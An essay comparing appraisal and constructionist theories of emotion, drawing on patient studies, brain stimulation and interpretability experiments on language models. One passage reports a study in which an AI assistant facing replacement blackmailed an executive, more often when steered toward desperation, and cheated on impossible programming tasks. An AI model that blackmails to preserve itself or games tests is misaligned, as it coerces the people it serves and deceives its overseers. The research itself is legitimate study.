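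Patients with similar damage also differ. According to the review *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, half of the reported patients with amygdala damage recognised fear normally. Barrett writes that AM shows no change in fear-related behaviour. Khalsa and colleagues disagree, citing earlier tests in which both twins responded abnormally to visual threats.

Constructionists explain such differences by degeneracy, meaning that different brain regions can produce the same emotion. If AM's fear is normal, other regions may produce it. This explanation is plausible, especially for damage that people have lived with for years. Khalsa and colleagues could not rule out that the twins' brains had rewired, or that some working tissue remained in the central part of the amygdala.

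But this explanation can be used to defend almost any theory. A theorist can say that the damaged region contributed to an emotion if the emotion changes, and that another region has taken over if it doesn't. Appraisal theorists can use the same defence, since they also think that people can evaluate relevance in several ways. To make the claim testable, theorists have to name the substitute region in advance. For example, a constructionist could predict which region responds to a snake in AM's brain but not in BG's, and then test the prediction with a scan.

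Temporary interference would also help, because the brain has little time to rewire itself. Focused ultrasound can reach deep structures without surgery, and in 2025 Barksdale and colleagues reported that it reduced activity in the left amygdala. A brief disruption still can't rule out substitutes that already existed. Finding a substitute wouldn't decide between the theories either, because researchers would still have to learn whether it evaluates events or conceptualizes feelings.

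### Sorting faces without emotion concepts

The most direct evidence on the loss of concepts comes from people with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys tissue at the front of the temporal lobes and gradually makes people forget what words and things mean. In *Emotion Perception, but not Affect Perception, Is Impaired With Semantic Memory Loss*, Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues (2014) compared three such patients, EG, FZ and CP, with 44 healthy older adults.

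Each person was asked to sort photographs of scowling, pouting, wide-eyed, wrinkle-nosed, smiling and neutral faces into whatever groups seemed meaningful, without emotion words as a guide. The last column of the table shows how many unpleasant faces ended up in a pile mostly of a different unpleasant expression.

| Who sorted the faces | Piles | Confusions between unpleasant expressions, as a share of all faces |
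|---|---|---|
| EG | 3 | 46.7% |
| FZ | 4 | 44.4% |
| CP | 4 | 36.1% |
| Healthy adults, on average | 7.8 | 21.7% |

EG called his three piles "happy", "nothing" and "rough". The patients almost never mixed smiling faces with unpleasant ones, so they still perceived whether a face looked pleasant. The difference between CP and the healthy adults was only borderline significant.

Further tests ruled out simpler explanations. When the researchers started each pile with a photograph of one expression, EG matched the rest perfectly, and FZ and CP made about half as many of these confusions as before. FZ and CP also sorted the pictures by person without mistakes, so they could see the faces and follow instructions. Labelling the piles with emotion words helped them less than the photographs did. CP asked what anger was, and an explanation did not help her sort the faces.

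This is good evidence that people need concepts to see a scowl as anger and not just as something unpleasant. But the experiment tested how people perceive emotion in posed photographs, and didn't require anyone to become angry or afraid. Lindquist and colleagues state that they did not design the study to test appraisal models. Scherer's theory is mainly about how emotions arise, so he could accept that recognising them in others takes learned knowledge.

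The researchers' choice of patients slightly favours Scherer. To exclude people with more general emotional problems, they selected patients whose social conduct and tendencies to approach or avoid things were clinically normal. So people who had lost much of their understanding of anger and fear still behaved appropriately, as far as clinicians could tell. A constructionist can reply that pleasant and unpleasant feelings are enough to guide approach and avoidance. A clinical assessment is too coarse to show whether the patients reacted differently to an insult and a threat.

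Lindquist and colleagues also noticed that no patient sorted the faces by appraisals, such as whether the person seemed to be in control. They suggest that knowledge of appraisals may be part of the concepts that the disease destroys, and call for a test. Researchers could show patients a silent film in which one person shoves another, either on purpose or by accident, and ask who deserves a telling-off. If patients who can't tell anger from fear still judge blame correctly, appraisals don't depend on emotion concepts in the way constructionists suggest.

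Later work has extended the findings on perception. Souter, Lindquist and Jefferies (2021), in *Impaired emotion perception and categorization in semantic aphasia*, report that people who have trouble retrieving the knowledge they need, usually after a stroke, also have trouble perceiving and categorizing emotions. Evidence on felt emotion has grown more slowly. Lindquist and colleagues (2015) called concept knowledge essential to perceptions "and perhaps even experiences" of emotion. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, published in 2026, predicts that patients with semantic dementia will have trouble constructing emotions, but supports this with studies of how these patients perceive other people's emotions.

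### Taking words away and adding them

Researchers can briefly weaken a concept in healthy people through semantic satiation, in which repeating a word makes it seem to lose its meaning. After saying "anger" aloud 30 times, people are slower and less accurate at judging whether two scowling faces match. The effect is too brief for the brain to have rewired itself, and the task does not require naming an emotion.

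People may still be able to perceive emotions without words. Gendron and colleagues (2012) note that people often do better than chance when experimenters remove emotion words from a task, though they may be thinking of the words anyway. Doyle and colleagues (2021) raise the possibility that an emotion word helps mainly by reminding people of a situation. "Anger" might bring to mind a quarrel, and thinking of the quarrel might account for most of the word's effect. An appraisal theorist would welcome that explanation, because quarrels and narrow escapes differ largely in how people appraise them.

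A meta-analysis by Brooks and colleagues (2017) used a database of 386 imaging studies, with 7,333 participants, to compare brain activity in tasks that included emotion words with activity in tasks that did not. Regions that process meaning were active more often when emotion words were present, and the amygdala was active more often when they were absent. More general words, such as "pleasant", did not have the same effect. Brooks and colleagues interpret this in constructionist terms, suggesting that without an emotion word, people are less sure what a face or feeling means, and the amygdala responds to the uncertainty.

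Appraisal theorists would say that the words change how people label an emotion, not what sets it off. That accounts for the extra activity in regions that process meaning, but not for the difference in the amygdala, whose activity they place at the start of the emotion. To explain that difference, they would have to add that labelling changes the evaluation, perhaps because naming a frightening picture makes it seem less urgent. This is consistent with Scherer's model, in which later steps can alter earlier ones.

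The comparison is also weaker than an experiment because the 386 studies were not randomly assigned to use or omit emotion words. Studies that ask people to choose a label may differ in other ways from studies that ask them only to look, such as in how hard people have to think. To test the appraisal theorist's explanation, researchers would have to vary the words within one experiment and measure whether they change the first bodily response or only later ones.

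### Electrical stimulation

Surgeons can also pass a small current through the electrodes they implant in epilepsy patients. In 1978 Halgren and colleagues reported that most stimulations of the amygdala and hippocampus in 36 patients produced no experience the patients could describe. After the other stimulations, patients reported anxiety, sensations in the body, déjà vu or dreamlike scenes, and the kind of experience depended more on the patient than on the exact position of the electrode. Lanteaume and colleagues found in 2007 that stimulating the right amygdala produced unpleasant emotions, especially fear and sadness, while stimulating the left could also produce happiness.

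Feelings depend on other regions too. In *Intensity of affective experience is modulated by magnitude of intracranial electrical stimulation*, Yih, Beam and colleagues (2019) stimulated the orbitofrontal, cingulate and insular cortices and showed that the strength of the current affected how intense the experience was. In *Intracranial stimulation and EEG feature analysis reveal affective salience network specialization*, Metzger, Kalva and colleagues (2023) found that patients rated faces as happier during stimulation of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex.

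Constructionists can argue that if similar currents lead to fear in one patient and déjà vu in another, the region probably supplies something that each brain develops in its own way. But current spreads along connections, and no two electrodes sit in quite the same place or kind of tissue, so we should expect some variety whichever theory is right. Appraisal theorists can explain a feeling that has no outside cause by saying that the current bypassed the evaluation and started the response directly. As Moors noted, most of them don't regard appraisal as the only possible cause of an emotional response.

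Stimulation would be more useful for blocking a process than for evoking a feeling. *Direct Exploration of the Role of the Ventral Anterior Temporal Lobe* reports that recordings and stimulation in six patients confirmed that one part of the temporal lobe is important for understanding meaning. Researchers could stimulate that area for a few seconds while a patient plays a simple game. In one condition an opponent would cheat the patient, and in the other the patient would risk a loss that nobody caused. The researchers would first adjust the conditions until patients found them equally unpleasant and arousing, then record sweating, heart rate, facial muscle activity and whether the patient retaliated or played safe.

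If Scherer's theory is right, the patient should still respond differently to the two conditions during stimulation, as long as they understand what is happening in the game. If anger and fear depend on concepts, the responses should become more alike. Constructionists would have to agree beforehand that retaliating and playing safe count as signs of anger and fear. Otherwise, they could explain any remaining difference as behaviour without emotion, since they already hold that animals attack and flee without having either emotion.

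## What the internal states of artificial neural networks could show

An experimenter can come much closer to suppressing only the concept of anger in an artificial neural network than in a brain, where an electrode's current spreads and nobody knows exactly which cells the concept depends on. Researchers have therefore begun to look for appraisals and emotion concepts inside large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT.

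### What researchers can measure and change

Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The model turns each word into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through layers, 16 in a small model and several dozen in a larger one. Each layer adjusts the numbers, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier words. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations.

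To find out whether the activations carry information about, say, how much control a character has over events, researchers usually train a linear probe:

estimated control = v · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, v is a list of weights and b is a constant. This is a decoding model like those researchers use on brain scans. The weights also define a direction, and moving the activations in that direction raises the estimate.

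Researchers can then change the activations and see what happens to the output:

- In steering, they add a multiple of a direction such as v while the model processes a text.
- In patching, they replace activations from one text with those from another, for instance by putting activations from an infuriating story into a sad one.
- In ablation, or knockout, they set some of the activations to zero or replace them with noise.

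Researchers can read every number in an artificial neural network exactly and at every step, without the blurring and delay of fMRI. They can also run the same story through the same network twice and change one thing the second time, whereas a human participant would remember the first version.

Probes still have the main weakness of decoding: they may rely on something other than what the researcher had in mind. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word vectors. This older technique gives each word one fixed list of numbers, based on which other words tend to appear near it. He averaged the vectors of all the words in a story, which discards their order. The stories avoided naming the character's emotion, yet the averages identified the right one of 12 emotions 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for guessing. Stories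 about grief, for example, share vocabulary with one another, so a successful probe doesn't show that a model has evaluated what happened in a story. The evidence from changing activations therefore matters more, and Barenholtz places such evidence outside his criticism.

### Changing appraisals in a language model

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the dispute between appraisal theory and constructionism. It used 6,800 short descriptions of real events, such as "A housemate came at me with a knife". The writers had chosen the emotion they felt from 13 options and rated the event on 23 appraisal variables. Ten language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters then named the writer's emotion. They agreed with the writer at least about 40 percent of the time, compared with about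 50 percent for human readers. Tak and colleagues analysed only the events on which model and writer agreed.

In all ten models, probes for emotion improved up to the middle layers and then levelled off. Copying ("patching") the output of the attention units, which gather information from earlier words, made a model give one event the emotion of another, but only in certain middle layers, which were layers 9 to 11 of 16 in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. When the researchers asked that model for the first word of a sentence instead of an emotion, the final layers mattered most, so the middle layers did not simply prepare whatever answer the model gave.

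Tak and colleagues then trained probes for appraisals in Llama 3.2 1B. Probes for different appraisals overlap, because pleasant events also tend to be, for example, more predictable. So before steering with one appraisal, the researchers removed whatever its direction shared with the others. If V is a table of the other appraisal directions, the part of v that is unique to one appraisal is

z = v − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀv

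and they added a multiple of z to the activations at layer 9. The model's answers moved much as appraisal theorists would expect:

| Change at layer 9 | Answers that became more common |
|---|---|
| More responsibility on another person | Anger |
| Less responsibility on another person | Guilt |
| More pleasant | Joy and pride |
| Less pleasant | Sadness, guilt and anger |
| More pleasant, less responsibility on another person | Pride, but not joy |

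The last row is the most impressive because the combination selected one pleasant emotion over another. The same changes produced answers that made little psychological sense when applied to early layers, and had very little effect in late layers.

This result does not establish that appraisals cause emotions, even in the model. As Tak and colleagues concede, the appraisals may only be correlated with the emotions, or the causation may run the other way. They removed the overlap between appraisals but not the overlap between appraisals and emotions, and in the layers up to about the tenth, the direction for another person's responsibility was still similar to the direction for anger. Adding the responsibility direction may therefore have pushed the model straight towards "anger" without any evaluation of who was to blame. The probes don't show that appraisals come first either, since those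 for appraisals and those for emotions both levelled off at around layer 10. Adding emotion directions from layer 9 onwards also changed the model's answers. The researchers tested the two kinds of steering separately and did not test whether one works through the other, so the experiment does not compare the appraisal account with the concept account.

An earlier experiment, inspired by constructionist ideas, has the same gap. In *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, Li, Su and colleagues (2023), including Lindquist, studied RoBERTa, an older language model. They looked for units that reflected 14 attributes of 27 emotions, including pleasantness, arousal, six appraisals and resemblance to six facial expressions. For 12 of the 14 attributes, setting the attribute's units to zero made the model worse at recognising emotions in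 online comments than setting the same number of random units to zero. Li and colleagues treated the appraisals as parts of emotion concepts from the start, but an appraisal theorist could describe setting those units to zero as removing an evaluation, and would predict the same drop in performance.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, studies emotion in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the researchers had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics without using the word or its synonyms. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a direction, or emotion vector, for each word, such as "afraid" or "desperate".

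The vectors respond to what a situation means as well as to its wording. In one test, a delighted user says that a painkiller has worked and asks for more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, raised activity along the "terrified" vector, but only in later layers, where the model had combined the number with its context. An appraisal theorist would call this an evaluation of danger. However, Sofroniew and colleagues did not look for a representation of danger separate from that of terror, so the example cannot show whether the model represented the danger before the terror.

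They also compared the vectors with human ratings of emotion words. The dimension along which the vectors varied most correlated with pleasantness at 0.81, and the second with arousal at 0.66. They didn't find this surprising, since simple word vectors have a similar structure.

The steering results are more informative. In one scenario, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 percent, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. Pleasantness alone does not explain these changes, because adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Adding "desperate" also made the model cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, sometimes without any sign of emotion in what it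 wrote, so the vectors can change behaviour without first changing the emotion words in the text.

A constructionist might welcome the finding that changing the representation of a concept changes what the network does next, and Sofroniew and colleagues note a resemblance to the theory of constructed emotion. But desperation also combines high urgency with few ways of coping, and an appraisal theorist could argue that these two evaluations cause the change. The study did not test appraisal variables, so its results cannot show which description is better.

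The emotion researchers Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that a single consistent vector for fear looks more like knowledge of what "fear" means than like an emotional process, because brain activity during fear varies so much between people and situations. They may be right that the vectors represent knowledge, but the consistency is poor evidence for it. Each vector is an average over about 1,200 stories, and researchers can compute an average however much the stories differ, just as a classifier can summarise brain activity with a pattern that never occurs. It would be more useful to measure how much the activations vary between stories about the same emotion, and whether appraisals account for the variation.

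### Other studies of 2025 and 2026

Most other recent work looks for pleasantness or emotion categories and leaves out appraisals. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the arrangement of emotions matched human ratings of pleasantness and arousal in 36 of 42 layers of one model and 17 of 32 layers of another. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) found that unpleasantness depends causally on early layers and pleasantness on middle to late ones, which fits badly with a single scale running from bad to good. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) extends the Anthropic method to models that anyone can download. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traced circuits of units for six basic emotions and used them to control the emotion that a model expresses. Finding a circuit for anger does little to support basic emotion theory, because the researchers had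 organised their search by those six categories. None of the four papers compared appraisals with concepts.

*CAREBench* (2026) tests appraisals by changing the appraisal information given to a model and checking whether its emotion ratings change as people's do. Models matched people most closely on relevance and goal congruence. Some models predicted negative emotions reasonably well but were much less sensitive to the changes, so a model can get the emotion right without relying on appraisals as people do. The benchmark measures only a model's answers, so it cannot show whether the model reached them through an emotion category.

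One study, Keeman's *Whether, Not Which* (2026), does separate an early process from a later one. Keeman tested six models on 96 scenes he wrote to suggest an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two beside a small urn. Probes distinguished these scenes from neutral ones perfectly after 9 to 38 percent of the layers, while probes for which of eight emotions a scene suggested performed best later. The early probe classed none of 24 detailed but unemotional scenes as emotional, so it was not just detecting vivid writing.

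This order fits both Scherer's sequence, with relevance first and the other appraisals afterwards, and a constructionist account, with affect first and categorization second. Keeman calls the early signal "affective salience", which again raises the difficulty of telling salience from relevance. Almost any theory would also predict this order, because telling emotional scenes from neutral ones is easier than choosing among eight emotions.

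Keeman's patching results are also hard to interpret. Putting activations from, say, a text about rage into a scene of grief succeeded in all 17 cases. He concludes that the patch carried a general signal that the text was emotional, which helped the model recognise the grief. But elsewhere he defines success as a shift towards the source text's emotion, which would mean the patch carried rage. The study did not test the appraisal account against the concept account, and these 17 cases could not decide between them.

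### Does an appraisal work through the emotion category?

The missing experiment is a mediation test, which would show whether one thing affects another directly or through something in between. Suppose a model processes stories in which Maria's project loses its funding, each ending before she reacts. Researchers find a direction in the model's activations for control over the outcome by comparing stories in which someone could still reverse the decision with stories in which nobody could. Raising control should shift Maria's likely reaction from sadness toward anger.

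The researchers should measure that shift using the probabilities the model assigns to Maria's possible actions, rather than by asking it to name her emotion. A model almost has to represent the category of anger before it can produce the word "anger", so asking for the word would bias the test towards concepts. The researchers could instead compare the probability that she demands a meeting with the head of finance, which readers judge typical of anger, with the probability that she goes home and cancels her plans, which readers judge typical of sadness. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is the log-odds of an angry reaction.

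The test then has three steps:

1. Run the unchanged story, and record the log-odds and the activations along the emotion directions at every layer.
2. Run it again with control raised at a middle layer. The change in log-odds is the total effect.
3. Run it a third time with control raised, but at every later layer put the emotion part of the activations back to what it was in the first run.

If the columns of Q are perpendicular directions that together span the emotion vectors, the third step replaces the activations h with

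h − QQᵀh + QQᵀh₀

where h₀ is the activations from the first run. The second term removes the current emotion part and the third puts the original one back.

Suppose the two reactions are the only options and the angry one starts at 30 percent, a log-odds of −0.85. Raising control adds 1.2 to the log-odds, which brings the angry reaction to 59 percent. With the emotion category held fixed, it adds only 0.3, which brings the angry reaction to 37 percent. So three quarters of the effect (0.9 of the 1.2) depends on a change in the emotion category.

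This result would fit constructionism, because control apparently matters mainly by making the situation count as one for anger. Discrete appraisal theorists such as Roseman would have predicted it too, since they also think that appraisals affect the response through the emotion. It would count against Scherer, who expects appraisals to act on the response directly and would have predicted a remaining value closer to 1.0.

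Researchers need to make three checks before drawing these conclusions. First, they have to remove any overlap between the control direction and the emotion directions before adding the control direction, or they will repeat the problem in Tak and colleagues' experiment. Second, they should hold as many random directions fixed as there are emotion directions, to check that the effect doesn't shrink under any interference with the later layers. Third, they should put the emotion part from the second run into the unchanged story. If that produces a change of about 0.9, the simple division into direct and indirect effects holds. If it produces only 0.4, control and the category act in combination, and the 0.9 can't be attributed to either alone.

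The source of the remaining 0.3 is uncertain too. It may be a direct effect of control, or it may have passed through a part of the category representation that the emotion directions did not capture.

### The reverse intervention

To separate discrete appraisal theory from constructionism, researchers would have to run the test in the opposite direction, changing the model's category from sadness to anger and checking whether its representation of control changes too. Lindquist and colleagues hold that conceptualization can produce appraisals, so if the model categorizes Maria's state as anger, it should begin to represent the decision as one that somebody could reverse. On a discrete appraisal theory, the category comes after the appraisals, so changing it should leave them mostly unchanged.

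| Intervention | Scherer's theory | Discrete appraisal theory | Constructionism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise control, hold the category fixed | Most of the effect remains | Most of the effect disappears | Most of the effect disappears |
| Change the category to anger | Control changes little | Control changes little | Control rises too |

Suppose changing the category raises the log-odds of an angry reaction by 1.0, but by only 0.4 when the researchers hold control fixed. More than half of the effect then depends on a change in control, which would favour constructionism. If the increase were still 0.9 with control fixed, most of the effect would not depend on a change in control, and together with the first result this would favour discrete appraisal theory.

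Activity in these models flows only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier words to later ones, so a category that forms in layer 10 cannot affect control in layer 9 for the same word. The researchers would therefore have to change the category early in the story and measure control several words later, or the design would guarantee that control stays the same.

Each side would also need to give up, in advance, one way of explaining away an unfavorable result. Scherer allows later steps to alter earlier ones, so he could accept some rise in control after a change of category, and he would have to say how much. A constructionist could object that control is part of the concept of anger, so removing the overlap between the two directions removes part of the concept. That objection is fair if the directions turn out to be inseparable, but then the model would have nothing that corresponds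 to a separate appraisal, and a constitutive theory would describe it best.

The test is feasible because Tak and colleagues have already extracted both kinds of direction from a model that runs on modest hardware, and they have published their code.

### Training without emotion words

Researchers can also change what a model learns, which nobody could do with a child. They could train one copy of a network on text without "anger", "furious", "afraid" or any other emotion word and, for a fair comparison, train a second copy on the same text with equally many words of other kinds removed instead.

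If constructionists are right about what emotion words do, the second network should have trouble treating an insult, a cancelled flight and a stolen idea as the same kind of event, though it should still tell good from bad. This would be similar to how patients who lost their concepts sorted faces. An appraisal theorist would expect the second network to still distinguish events by blame and control, and to predict different behaviour after an insult than after a threat.

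If the second network still formed a category like anger, that would show that emotion words are not necessary for the category, but concepts still might be. Text also describes slammed doors and clenched fists, and a network could learn much of the same concept from those descriptions. When Barenholtz removed every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym from a set of online comments, word vectors identified the emotions of the remaining comments almost as well as before. Those vectors came from text that included emotion words, though, so only retraining without those words can show what a network learns from the rest of the text.

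The order in which representations appear during training could also provide evidence. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) examined saved copies of a model from different stages of its training. Steering worked earlier for anger and fear than for surprise, disgust and sadness. Until almost halfway through training, the direction for anger looked like noise. The study did not track appraisals such as blame and control. If these became usable well before anger did, that would suggest that the model builds the category of anger out of them.

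That evidence would be weaker than evidence from the mediation test. A model may learn about blame first only because blame comes up more often in text, or because it is easier to learn to distinguish two alternatives than twenty. The order in which a model learns things also need not be the order in which it uses them. Many children can spell words before they learn to read silently, but skilled readers don't spell out each word.

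### From models to people

Even a perfect mediation test would mainly show how a language model infers what people feel and do. Applying the result to people calls for caution, partly because the model learned from human writing, which already ties appraisals to emotion words. When people write that they were furious because somebody lied to them, they are often giving their own theory of why they felt that way. A model that has learned this theory will infer anger from blame whether or not blame causes anger in people.

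The model may also represent a character's emotion rather than any state of its own. Tak and colleagues asked their models what the writer of a description had felt. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude uses the same emotion vectors for the user, for fictional characters and for the assistant it plays, and that these vectors mostly represent whichever emotion helps predict the next few words. They looked for a representation that tracks one character's emotion throughout a conversation but did not find a convincing one. The models are therefore more like Skerry and Saxe's participants, who read about Naomi and her boss, than like Maria at her meeting.

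The lack of a body matters most for constructionism, because a model without a heartbeat or a gut has no bodily state for core affect to represent. The pleasantness that researchers find in its activations reflects what people have written about pleasant and unpleasant things. A language model can thus test claims about emotion concepts, but not the claim that people make anger by applying such a concept to bodily feeling. Li and colleagues likewise do not take their results to show whether feelings depend on language. The lack of a body also limits tests of Scherer's theory, which explains how evaluations drive the heart, face and muscles, because the model can only predict these responses.

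Some conclusions do carry over to people, mostly about what is possible. Li and colleagues' model had no visual or bodily experience, but it could still tell 27 emotions apart in written comments. This refutes the claim that recognising emotions from descriptions requires sensory experience of them, though it doesn't show that people recognise emotions without using such experience. Similarly, if control changed a network's behaviour while the emotion category stayed fixed, that would prove that a system can work as Scherer describes, but researchers would still have to find out whether the brain does.

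Networks may be most useful for checking the methods of brain imaging. Researchers could build one network in which appraisals drive the response directly and another in which everything passes through an emotion category first. They could then degrade the activations of both until they were as coarse, slow and noisy as fMRI data, and ask colleagues who don't know which is which to tell them apart using the encoding models and similarity analyses they use on brains. If the colleagues failed, there would be little reason to expect those analyses to show whether a brain works as appraisal or constructionist theories claim. An analysis that succeeded would be worth running on people.
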